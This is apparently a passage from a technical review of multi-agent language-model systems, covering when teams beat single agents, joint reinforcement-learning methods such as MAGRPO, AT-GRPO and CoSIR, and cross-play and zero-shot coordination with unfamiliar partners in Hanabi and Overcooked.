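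The agents in Cemri and colleagues' systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of its failure types have no equivalent in the earlier list, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability it needs.

### Is it the talk or the extra computation?

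A team of five agents that talk for three rounds calls the model about 15 times. Comparing this team with a single agent that answers once gives the team a large advantage, because a single agent can also improve its score by answering many times and taking the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites experiments by Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of models and tests. On average, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote among five agents' initial answers was correct 74.7% of the time. When the agents then debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%, even though the debate used more computation than the vote.

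Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons that included repeated sampling and in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared against repeated sampling. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents and teams with equal budgets of reasoning tokens, using three model families and questions that require several linked steps. The single agents matched or beat the teams.

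Information theory gives one reason. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_0$ the information every agent has, and $X_1,\dots,X_K$ the information that only one agent has. If the private information adds nothing about the answer, neither can the agents' conversation $H$:

$$I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K\mid X_0)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad I(Y;H\mid X_0)=0$$

Here $I$ is again mutual information. Five agents with the same question and documents can only tell each other what is already in those documents. They may still help each other reason, because a model does not draw every possible conclusion from what it reads, but a single agent can also reason for longer.

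Talk can help when agents have different information, but it may not, as the hidden-profile groups showed. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of that task, agents running an open-weight model debated from different evidence. They did worse than random choice among the four options, and worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content.

### Separable parts and checkable answers

Talk is most likely to be enough when agents can work on separate parts of a task and recognise a correct result. Kim and colleagues tested how much the structure of the task matters by comparing single agents with the four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks. They kept the tools, prompts and computation the same.

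Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Decentralised teams gained 9.2% on web browsing, where agents can search in different directions. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones. A single agent has the whole history, while team members must compress what they know into messages. They also split a fixed token budget, which leaves less for each agent's own reasoning.

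Mistakes did less damage when an orchestrator could catch them before combining the agents' results. By Kim and colleagues' measure, centralised teams, which had such an orchestrator, amplified errors 4.4 times, compared with 17.2 times for independent agents. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent was right more than about 45% of the time. That figure is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in results. The model was better at ranking the options, and correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it.

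A team can also learn how to organise its conversations while its models stay the same. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, built a mathematics team from o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. It learned from 15 training problems in these steps:

1. The team began with a standard procedure in which the agents answered separately, debated for two rounds and voted.
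2. One member read the transcripts and results, then proposed changes to the agents' roles, the order of discussion or who took part in each phase.
3. The team tried the new strategy on the same problem. If it worked, the team tested it on five others.
4. Pappu and colleagues kept up to ten strategies that complemented each other and made no further changes.

In one learned strategy, DeepSeek-V3 proposes alternative solutions because it sometimes catches cases that the other two agents miss. Those two agents then check its disputed steps without it. On a new problem, the team runs all its strategies, and one member chooses the solution with the strongest written support.

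A second team, with three other models, learned strategies for questions about knowledge and logic. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Three copies of one model, with the learned strategies | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| One model playing every role, with similar computation | 58.7 | 72.1 |
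| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0 | 79.6 |
| Self-organising team | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Perfect choice among the team's solutions | 75.2 | 87.9 |

In mathematics and physics, the team did better than a perfect judge would have by picking the best of its members' separate answers. In one problem, all three members were wrong at first. o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction. Some of the advantage may come from extra attempts, because the team could try up to ten strategies while the judge had three answers to choose from.

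Three copies of one model did no better than a single copy that played all the roles in turn, so conversation between identical agents added nothing measurable. The large gain appeared only when the team combined different models, which fits the other evidence that agents need to bring something different to a discussion. The teams also relied on more than communication, because their strategies came from a search that rewarded the team's results, although the models' weights stayed fixed.

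Pappu and colleagues then asked why the teams gained more on some benchmarks than on others. They showed ten outside models one correct and one incorrect solution from a team and recorded how often the models chose the correct one. Across eight benchmarks, teams improved more on their best member when correct solutions were easier to recognise (rank correlation 0.90). Eight benchmarks are a small sample, and nobody has yet tested whether making solutions easier to check would increase the gains.

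The knowledge and logic team lost accuracy because it did not always recognise its correct solutions. It produced at least one correct solution for 87.9% of the questions but chose a correct one for only 72.8%. The Fermat team did not have to judge which proofs were correct, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

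## What does joint training add to teams of language models?

Pappu and colleagues improved their teams without changing the models' weights. Developers can also update the weights using the team's results, as earlier researchers did with small networks. So far, this joint training has helped most when no agent can finish the task alone. When one agent can do the task alone, part of a trained team's advantage may come from better individual skills, extra attempts or tools.

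### Scoring a team's attempts

Methods such as MAPPO need a critic that uses the whole team's observations. Language-model agents read and write long texts, which makes such a critic hard to train. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes this training as resource-intensive and unstable at this scale. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training a single language model, needs no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average for that group of answers.

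Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to teams. Their method, MAGRPO (multi-agent GRPO), works like this:

1. Each agent receives its own prompt for the same task, and the team makes $G$ complete attempts.
2. A reward function scores each attempt as a whole.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score $R^{(g)}$ to get its advantage:

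$$A^{(g)}=R^{(g)}-\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}R^{(k)}$$

4. Every agent learns from that same advantage. If it is positive, the text each agent wrote in that attempt becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

When an attempt has several turns, the score for each turn counts the rewards from then to the end. Suppose that one agent writes a short summary of an article, another writes a detailed one, and the pair makes four attempts:

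| Attempt | Team score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |

MAGRPO uses the third column. Ordinary GRPO and some other team methods use the fourth, which keeps updates at a similar size whether the scores are close together or far apart. As with MAPPO's shared advantage, both texts in attempt 3 become less likely, even if only one was poor. If all four attempts score the same, the agents learn nothing from them.

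Each agent's update needs only its own text and the common advantage. Peshkin and colleagues' argument therefore implies that separate learners given the same scores would make the same updates as joint training. The agents learn to coordinate because they practise together and share a score.

Liu and colleagues trained pairs of 1.7-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and to expand paper abstracts into introductions. The table gives the reward as a percentage of its maximum range.

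| Method | Summaries | Introductions | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 36.7 | 44.9 | 6.5–6.6 |
| Untrained pair, writing in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 21.7 | 87.7 | 4.3 |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 4.3 |
| MAGRPO pair, writing in parallel | 94.5 | 93.1 | 2.1 |

The trained agents wrote at the same time without seeing each other's text, so they had learned a convention that replaced discussion. But the reward measured simple features: the lengths of the two texts, the number of words they shared, and the number of transition words they used. On the summaries, the length score rose from 25.9 to 98.7, while the shared-vocabulary score was already 98.3 before training. Every baseline was untrained, so the comparison does not show whether a single trained model could have learned the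 same rules.

### When attempts stop being comparable

GRPO compares answers fairly when they all respond to the same prompt. In a team, an agent's prompt soon includes its teammates' earlier messages, which differ between attempts.

Suppose a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. After the first turn, the program passes 90% of the reference tests in attempt A and 10% in attempt B. In the second turn, A's coder introduces a bug that lowers the score to 70%, while B's coder fixes a serious error and raises the score to 40%. Naive grouping compares each score with the average of 55%, so it gives A's bug an advantage of +15 points and B's repair −15. Such errors average out over enough attempts, since A's coder would have scored even higher without the bug, but a group of four or eight may be too small.

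AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Stronger-MAS*, compares only responses that one agent wrote to one prompt:

1. When an agent's turn comes, it writes four candidate responses.
2. The trainer scores each candidate by adding the team's reward to a reward for the agent's own job. A tester, for instance, earns its own reward when a correct reference program passes its tests.
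3. The trainer calculates the advantages within this group of four.
4. The best candidate becomes part of the conversation, and the next agent responds to it.

With two agents and four turns, AT-GRPO produces 32 responses in eight groups, and the responses within each group can be compared fairly because they answer the same prompt. Four complete attempts would also contain 32 responses, but after the first turn no two would answer the same prompt. However, AT-GRPO scores candidates immediately, so a question that helps a teammate two turns later gets little credit unless that score reflects its value.

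The table gives the percentage of problems solved by 8-billion-parameter models. AT-GRPO's figures are for agents with separate weights.

| Task | One agent, GRPO | Untrained team | Team, naive grouping | Team, AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a path on a grid | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
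| CodeContests (programming) | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

Naive grouping made the team worse on all four programming and mathematics tests but worked as well as AT-GRPO for finding paths. On CodeContests and OlympiadBench, AT-GRPO barely improved on the untrained team.

Comparing the team with a single agent is less informative because, in the planning and mathematics tasks, the team includes an agent that runs code, while the single agent reasons or acts directly. The untrained team beat the trained single agent on the path task, 71% to 47%, and the code tool may explain much of that gap.

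### Training apart and training together

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether agents could train separately and then form a team. They used 1.7-billion-parameter models on the path task. One agent uses tools, and the other (labeled the "code agent" in their results table) checks the results and gives the final moves.

| Training and test | Solved (%) | Gain over one untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
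| One untrained agent | 5.0 | |
| Tool agent trained alone, tested alone | 11.0 | +6.0 |
| Code agent trained alone, tested alone | 14.5 | +9.5 |
| Both trained alone, tested as a team | 16.0 | +11.0 |
| Both trained together, tested as a team | 96.0 | +91.0 |
| Trained together, then swapped between roles | 6.0 | +1.0 |

Joint training with naive grouping raised the untrained team's score from 10% to 82%, so this large gain did not depend on AT-GRPO's grouping. Zhao and colleagues report that the tool agent learned to write correct search algorithms while its partner learned to interpret the output and correct the final plan.

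Part of this gain is individual skill that the agents acquired only in the team's workflow, because an agent that trained alone never had to respond to a partner's output. Training one agent at a time inside the team, with its partner fixed, would show how much of the gain requires both to learn at once. The swap shows that each agent had learned a particular job, but not that the two had adapted to each other, since it would also fail for two experts who had never done so. The task did not require two specialised models, as a single set of weights trained with AT-GRPO to play both roles also reached 96%.

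Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, use a small game to explain why training one agent may not be enough. In each turn, an agent can collaborate by offering a partial idea, which earns $R_{col}$, or act independently for a higher immediate reward, $R_{ind}$. Enough collaboration earns both agents $R_{syn}$ afterwards. If the partner collaborates with probability $\pi$, the learner should collaborate in the two-turn game when

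$$(R_{syn}-R_{ind})\,\pi\ \geq\ R_{ind}-R_{col}$$

The right side is what the learner gives up now, and the left side is what it can expect to gain later. The formula fits a game in which both agents must collaborate in the first turn. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 for $R_{syn}$, $R_{ind}$ and $R_{col}$, the learner should collaborate if its partner does at least 40% of the time.

With a fixed partner that collaborates 20% of the time, the learner learns to work alone. With one that collaborates 50% of the time, it learns to collaborate, but the pair succeeds in only half its games because the partner never improves. If both agents learn and both start at 50%, each gives the other a reason to collaborate more, until both always collaborate. If both start at 20%, joint training leads them away from collaboration, as it led the agents away from the best pair of actions in the climbing game.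 Park and colleagues therefore add rewards for successful collaboration.

Park and colleagues also studied versions with 10 and 20 turns. A learner with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 70% of the time, while two jointly optimised agents collaborated much more. They computed the joint policies directly as an equilibrium, so the result shows what joint training could achieve, but not that learners would achieve it.

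MAPoRL trains language models together as agents that debate a question over several turns. A verifier model, trained to estimate whether an answer is correct, scores every response. Each agent's reward combines the score of its current answer with the average scores of everyone's later answers, so an agent benefits from helping a teammate correct a mistake. Park and colleagues report that training models individually did not produce effective collaboration, but training them together improved results, and the benefit carried over to unfamiliar subjects.

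The roles a developer chooses can matter as much as the training. Zhao and colleagues compared results on school mathematics problems, all using the same small model. Debaters trained with MAPoRL scored 81.0%, up from 65.0% for a single untrained model. An untrained team with a reasoner and a tool user scored 84.4%, and training with AT-GRPO raised that to 88.7%.

### Four agents pool four numbers

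Individual skill cannot replace communication when each agent has information the others need. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (November 2026) presents a small experiment of this kind, which takes about five hours on two H200 chips and costs roughly $50. Four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model each receive a private whole number from 1 to 99. They can exchange messages, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in order.

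The news site oaoage gives the results in *TRL* (2026). Over 75 updates, the average success rate rose from 6.6% in the first five to 82.3% in the last five. The tokens used per attempt fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The final model solved 26 of the 32 problems kept out of training, or 81%.

An untrained team that made eight attempts at each problem succeeded at least once on 37.5% of problems, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. That is close to the 42% expected by chance from eight independent attempts with a 6.6% success rate each. The trained team solved twice as many problems with one attempt and about a thirteenth of the tokens. However, the main result comes from a single training run. A separate version, built with Hugging Face's TRL software, had reached 60.9% on the held-out problems after 50 updates.

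The task comes from a paper whose title, *s3*, stands for "simple scaling of swarms". In it, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained the same model for 200 updates. Each group contained eight team attempts, and every token that any agent wrote received its team's advantage. The reward was

$$R=S\left(1-0.25\,\frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875. A failed team earns 0 however much it writes, so it gains nothing by giving up early.

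With this reward, teams succeeded 93% of the time on new problems. Jha and colleagues also trained agents to imitate the teams' successful attempts, which produced a 35% success rate. Agents trained by imitation copy everything a successful team did, including its redundant messages, and learn nothing from failures.

When each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself, teams succeeded just 13% of the time. Sending its number could help only an agent's teammates, so agents learned to wait for the others, and many eventually sent nothing. With the team reward, agents learned to send first and read later. Early in training, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, every agent broadcast its number exactly once.

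The agents' prompt explained the task and included an example of a broadcast, so they did not invent the plan. Training mainly taught a very small model to follow it reliably. A more capable model might do so from the instructions alone.

Reliability matters more in larger teams. If each number reaches a given agent with probability 0.95, that agent gets all three missing numbers in a team of four 86% of the time, but all fifteen in a team of sixteen only 46% of the time. Jha and colleagues tested the four-agent policy in larger teams without retraining it. It still outperformed the policies from the other two training methods with up to twelve agents, but every method performed poorly with sixteen.

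### Rewarding useful messages

A team's final score doesn't show which messages helped. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can identify those messages. They call their method CoSIR (Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards).

Agents choose among four options, each with five ratings of −1, 0 or +1. The option with the highest total is best, but each agent sees only part of the table. For every agent, the program considers all the complete tables that fit what the agent knows, and calculates the probability that the truly best option $y^*$ comes out on top. The team's surprisal is

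$$\Phi=-\sum_i\log_2 P(y^*\mid K_i)$$

where $K_i$ is what agent $i$ knows. A message earns a reward for reducing this number. If it raises the probability of the best option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, it is worth two bits. If they already knew the rating, it is worth nothing.

This reward alone would encourage agents to invent helpful ratings. CoSIR therefore rewards statements only if they are true and the speaker has evidence for them. It penalises fabrication, but not true ratings that temporarily make the best option look worse. It rewards questions according to how much a truthful answer would help. Agents also give private answers, and earn rewards when their choices and calculations are consistent with what they have heard.

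Chen and colleagues then tested the agents on seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks. They compared CoSIR with training on the team's final result in the same environment. Each score in the table is the total across the seven tasks, so the maximum is 700.

| Model | Before training | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
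| Gemma-3-4B | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

CoSIR outperforms training on final results by an average of about three points per task. On a hidden-profile test, CoSIR raised Qwen3-8B's score from 64.2% to 75.0%, compared with 67.3% for training on final results. Other gains were small, such as Qwen3-4B's improvement of less than half a point on a test that required agents to combine facts from separate documents.

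Across three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, but the shares with withheld information and repeated steps hardly changed. CoSIR depends on a task where a program has access to every relevant fact and can calculate each one's value, which is rarely possible in open-ended work.

### Training part of the team

Developers do not have to train every agent. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to split a task among parallel subagents (Schmid, 2026, *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*). According to Jha and colleagues, the subagents stay fixed during this training.

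The orchestrator therefore has a stable environment, and its training is a single-agent problem. It can learn which jobs to delegate and how to word them, and to check the kinds of work its subagents often get wrong. But it cannot teach a subagent to ask about an unclear assignment or report a doubtful result.

Developers can instead keep the orchestrator fixed and train subagents to carry out assignments. If a program can check each part, a subagent gets clear feedback on its own work. But a subagent rewarded only for its own part has no more incentive to share facts than the agents that didn't share their numbers. Adding a reward for the team's final result gives it that incentive but makes its feedback noisier.

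*Bridging the Capability Gap* alternates between the two, which lets each side adapt to the other in turn. Avalon-M1, a system that Jha and colleagues describe, trains all agents on a collective reward but keeps a fixed hierarchy, in which a chief-executive agent hires up to eight specialists and writes their roles. *History Matters* (2026) trains agents to make a narrower choice: when to use their own pretrained policies and when to delegate to another agent, given that stronger policies cost more to run.

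Joint prompt tuning leaves the weights fixed and optimises the agents' instructions together. A program or another language model proposes changes, runs the team on sample problems and keeps the changes that improve the team's score. This takes less computation than training weights, and people can read the resulting prompts. It can get stuck for the same reason as agents in the climbing game. For example, one change might tell a writer to list its doubtful claims, and another might tell a checker to examine only the claims on that list. The two changes save work when made together. But the first alone adds text that nobody uses, and the second alone leaves the checker with nothing to examine, so a search that changes one prompt at a time would reject both.

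The search can also include the links between agents. Jha and colleagues review methods that optimise prompts and links together, use a network to propose links, or train a controller to choose which agent acts next. Removing a link saves tokens but can also prevent the team from getting a fact that only one member has. Jha and colleagues argue for training the agents themselves, because skills in the weights leave more of each agent's context free for the task.

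### When a team needs fewer attempts

In a simple model, a team should learn from fewer attempts than one agent that does the whole job if each part of the job is scored separately. Suppose the job has $N$ parts, and an untrained agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If only a complete solution earns a reward, the first success takes about $1/p^N$ attempts, whether one agent or $N$ agents do the work. With three parts and $p=0.1$, that is 1,000 attempts. If each part has its own score, each agent succeeds about once in ten attempts, and all three can learn at the same time.

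A common reward is also noisy. Suppose the team's score is the sum of the agents' separate contributions, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and a better habit would raise one agent's contribution by $d$. The number of attempts needed to detect the improvement is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{N\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

The factor $N$ disappears if that agent has its own score. A team of sixteen with only a common reward would therefore need about sixteen times as many attempts as one with separate scores. This saving comes from the separate scores, which a developer could also use to train a single agent on one part at a time.

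Dividing the job is itself useful when each agent can ignore most of what the others deal with. If a job has two parts with 100 possible situations each, a single agent that has to learn every combination faces 10,000, while two specialists face 100 each. The advantage shrinks if the best choice in one part depends on the other, or if the single agent can already recognise which details are irrelevant, as a pretrained language model often can.

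When the parts of a task depend on each other, as in the number-pooling task, joint training is worthwhile despite its noisier reward. The case for it is strongest when the agents must adapt to each other, a common reward reflects how well they do so, and the starting team succeeds often enough to learn. The number-pooling team barely met the last condition. Its success rate was 6.6%, so if all problems were equally hard, only about 42% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success.

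### Better teamwork or better individuals?

To show that a team has learned to cooperate, researchers need to compare it with individuals that had the same amount of training. Jha and colleagues did this with a second task, in which agents search a branching maze of 391 rooms for an exit. Each agent explores its own copy of the maze, and the team succeeds when any agent gets out. Since one agent can succeed alone, some of the team's success comes from having more searchers.

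The single agents trained on the same problems as the team, with as many agent runs per update and the same token allowance per agent. Jha and colleagues then ran several of them independently and counted a success if any found the exit. With six agents, the trained team's success rate was about seven percentage points higher than that of the independent agents. With four agents, the team size used in training, the trained team also did better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

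Other controls show where the advantage came from:

- **No messages.** Four agents that trained on the team reward without being able to communicate succeeded 19 percentage points less often. They tended to take the same first door, while communicating agents claimed different branches and entered fewer of the same rooms.
- **Individual rewards.** Agents that could communicate but earned a reward only for reaching the exit themselves did about as well as agents with a team reward. Reports from others helped each agent's own search, so there was little conflict between the two goals.
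- **No demonstrations.** Before reinforcement learning, the agents had imitated scripted explorers that announced their branches and reported dead ends. Without this stage, the team had no significant advantage over independent agents.

In the maze, communication helped, but much of the skill came from the demonstrations. The team reward added nothing measurable over individual rewards there, though it was essential in the number task. Both results come from one training run per condition, so the six random seeds used in testing measure how much a finished policy's results vary, but not how much a new training run might differ.

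As another control, Chen and colleagues tested their models on ordinary mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. Scores changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 percentage points, so a general improvement in ability is unlikely to explain the gains in collaboration. Individual ability may explain more of Avalon-M1's gain. Jha and colleagues report that a single agent with extended thinking achieved about three fifths of that gain with the same number of tokens, and that Avalon-M1's developers did not train a single agent on the same tasks.

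Researchers should also compare jointly trained teams with teams that can communicate but were not jointly trained. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, teams sharing their findings matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents, without any joint training. When a jointly trained team beats independent agents, part of its lead may therefore come from communication and not from the training.

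Even a team that passes all these tests may have learned to work only with its own members. Jha and colleagues gave agents random names and shuffled the list of teammates, which prevented conventions such as "agent 1 goes left". But all the agents shared the same weights, so each could still rely on its teammates having the same habits.

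## What happens when a teammate is new, faulty or dishonest?

A partner built by another developer may behave differently from the teammates an agent trained with. Even a familiar partner can break down or start sending false messages.

### Conventions that strangers do not know

Suppose two developers each train a pair of robots to use the narrow passage. In run A the northbound robot learns to go first, and in run B the southbound robot does. Both pairs work well. But if A's northbound robot meets B's southbound robot, both go and collide, and if A's southbound robot meets B's northbound robot, both wait forever. Neither developer would notice this during training, because each robot only meets its own partner.

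Researchers look for such private conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. For two pairs A and B, the cross-play score is

$$XP(A,B)=\tfrac12\left[J(\pi_1^A,\pi_2^B)+J(\pi_1^B,\pi_2^A)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and the subscripts show which role each policy plays. The self-play score is what each pair earns with its own members. As Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, explain, a large gap between average self-play and average cross-play means that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions.

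Agents can score far lower with new teammates than with their training partners in Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own. Players build a stack in each of five colours by playing cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and lose one of three lives for each card played out of order. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with SAD, then the best learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one such pairing, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

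### Training against arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they each get a reward of 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1. If an agent is then paired with a stranger that has settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. Both would do better choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can tell apart from the rest.

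Other-play leads agents to that lever by changing the objective. Ordinary training maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. Other-play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, or relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways to reorder the five colours. Before each training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent and translates between them as they play. If one agent hints "blue", its partner is equally likely to receive any of the five colours, so the agents cannot give blue a secret meaning.

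Hu and colleagues also tested a second aid, an extra training task in which agents predict whether each of their cards is playable.

| Training method | With training partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction helped more than other-play when each was used alone, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on facts about the cards. Other-play doesn't remove every private convention. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are reordered.

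Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random seed used for training, so playing well with agents trained by the same method did not ensure that it would play well with people.

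Other-play requires someone to list the game's symmetries in advance. Off-belief learning instead removes conventions by making agents interpret each other's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained at the method's first level scored 20.52 with familiar partners (self-play) and 20.41 with unfamiliar ones (cross-play), while other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36.

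All these cross-play tests used one research team's code. Two companies that followed the same published method would write different programs, and their agents might not work well together. Wolski and colleagues tested this by building 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, another cooperative card game. They kept the 11 that played well enough with themselves. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The small difference is reassuring, but the test covered one method and one game, and the same researchers wrote all the versions.

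### Cooking with people

Human teammates pose a further difficulty because they make mistakes and do not follow an optimised strategy. A teammate's mistake can ruin a plan that depended on them acting correctly, whereas an opponent's mistake in a competitive game helps the agent.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings in two, and trained a network on each half to imitate human play. One network served as a training partner for new agents, and the other stood in for a human in the tests.

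Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together, but with the stand-in human they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with the first imitator did much better, although it was a crude model of human behaviour. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gain to agents adapting to what the person was doing instead of acting as if the person would follow an ideal plan. However, a planning agent that relied on the wrong imitator often got stuck, and could do much worse than one with no human model.

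*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes how such agents fail. When a person left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. They had learned every step needed to make soup, but the kitchen no longer looked like the ones they had trained in.

The Overcooked tests gave agents no chance to practise with a new partner. Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can join an existing team, such as a group of soccer robots, and learn its teammates' abilities and habits while working with them. Hu and colleagues contrast this with zero-shot coordination, in which agents must cooperate at their first meeting without changing their policies, but can assume that their partners were also prepared to meet strangers. An operator who replaces one member of a working team usually faces the ad hoc problem, because the remaining members still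 expect their old teammate.

Agents can prepare for strangers by practising with many partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well:

1. They trained a population of agents separately, each with copies of itself, in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens.
2. They saved copies from early, middle and late in training, so that the population included weak partners.
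3. They froze the population and trained a new agent to work with all of it, again in many kitchens.
4. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

Varied surroundings alone were not enough. In a simpler task where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained only with their own copies earned about half as much with new partners and new goal positions as agents trained by the full method. In Overcooked, 73 people played with agents from six methods in two kitchens. They scored highest with the full method's agents and rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating, even though these agents had never trained in those kitchens and agents from four of the other methods had.

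### Writing a policy for a stranger

The largest recent change came from general-purpose language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a model the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a policy as an ordinary program. The model was told to write a program that would work with independently written partners, but it could test the program only against itself. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt. The finished program then played without the language model.

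In one kitchen where partners must establish a convention during the game, self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with unfamiliar partners. Other-play agents scored 121 and −3. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. Programs written by different models also worked together, and did so best when both models were among the strongest.

Hanabi was harder. The table gives average two-player scores, including scores with bots trained on records of human play and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions written down by human players.

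| Policy | Training partner | Other runs | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with more random exploration | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
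| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The second row shows the weakness of the usual test most clearly. Those agents were almost perfectly compatible across training runs, yet they played badly with both kinds of human-like partner. They had all learned the same way of playing, which was different from how people play.

Written conventions helped Fable's programs when they played with the bot that follows those conventions, but slightly hurt them with the bots trained on human games. A convention is useful only if the partner follows it too. The last row combines public conventions with joint training. Chirra and colleagues trained a network by self-play and rewarded it for matching the actions of a program written from the conventions. The network was nearly as skilled as the best trained agents and did better than them with both kinds of unfamiliar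 partner.

These runs are less independent than runs that start from random weights, because models learn from much of the same human text. For some models, that text may also have included descriptions of the tests. Both Claude models could name all six original kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could name none, but its programs still beat the older methods. Programs also remained compatible in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

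Capable models can still write programs that rely on private conventions. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise their self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Developers therefore have to ask for compatibility. All the partners in these experiments were programs, so the scores are not direct evidence of how well the programs would play with people.

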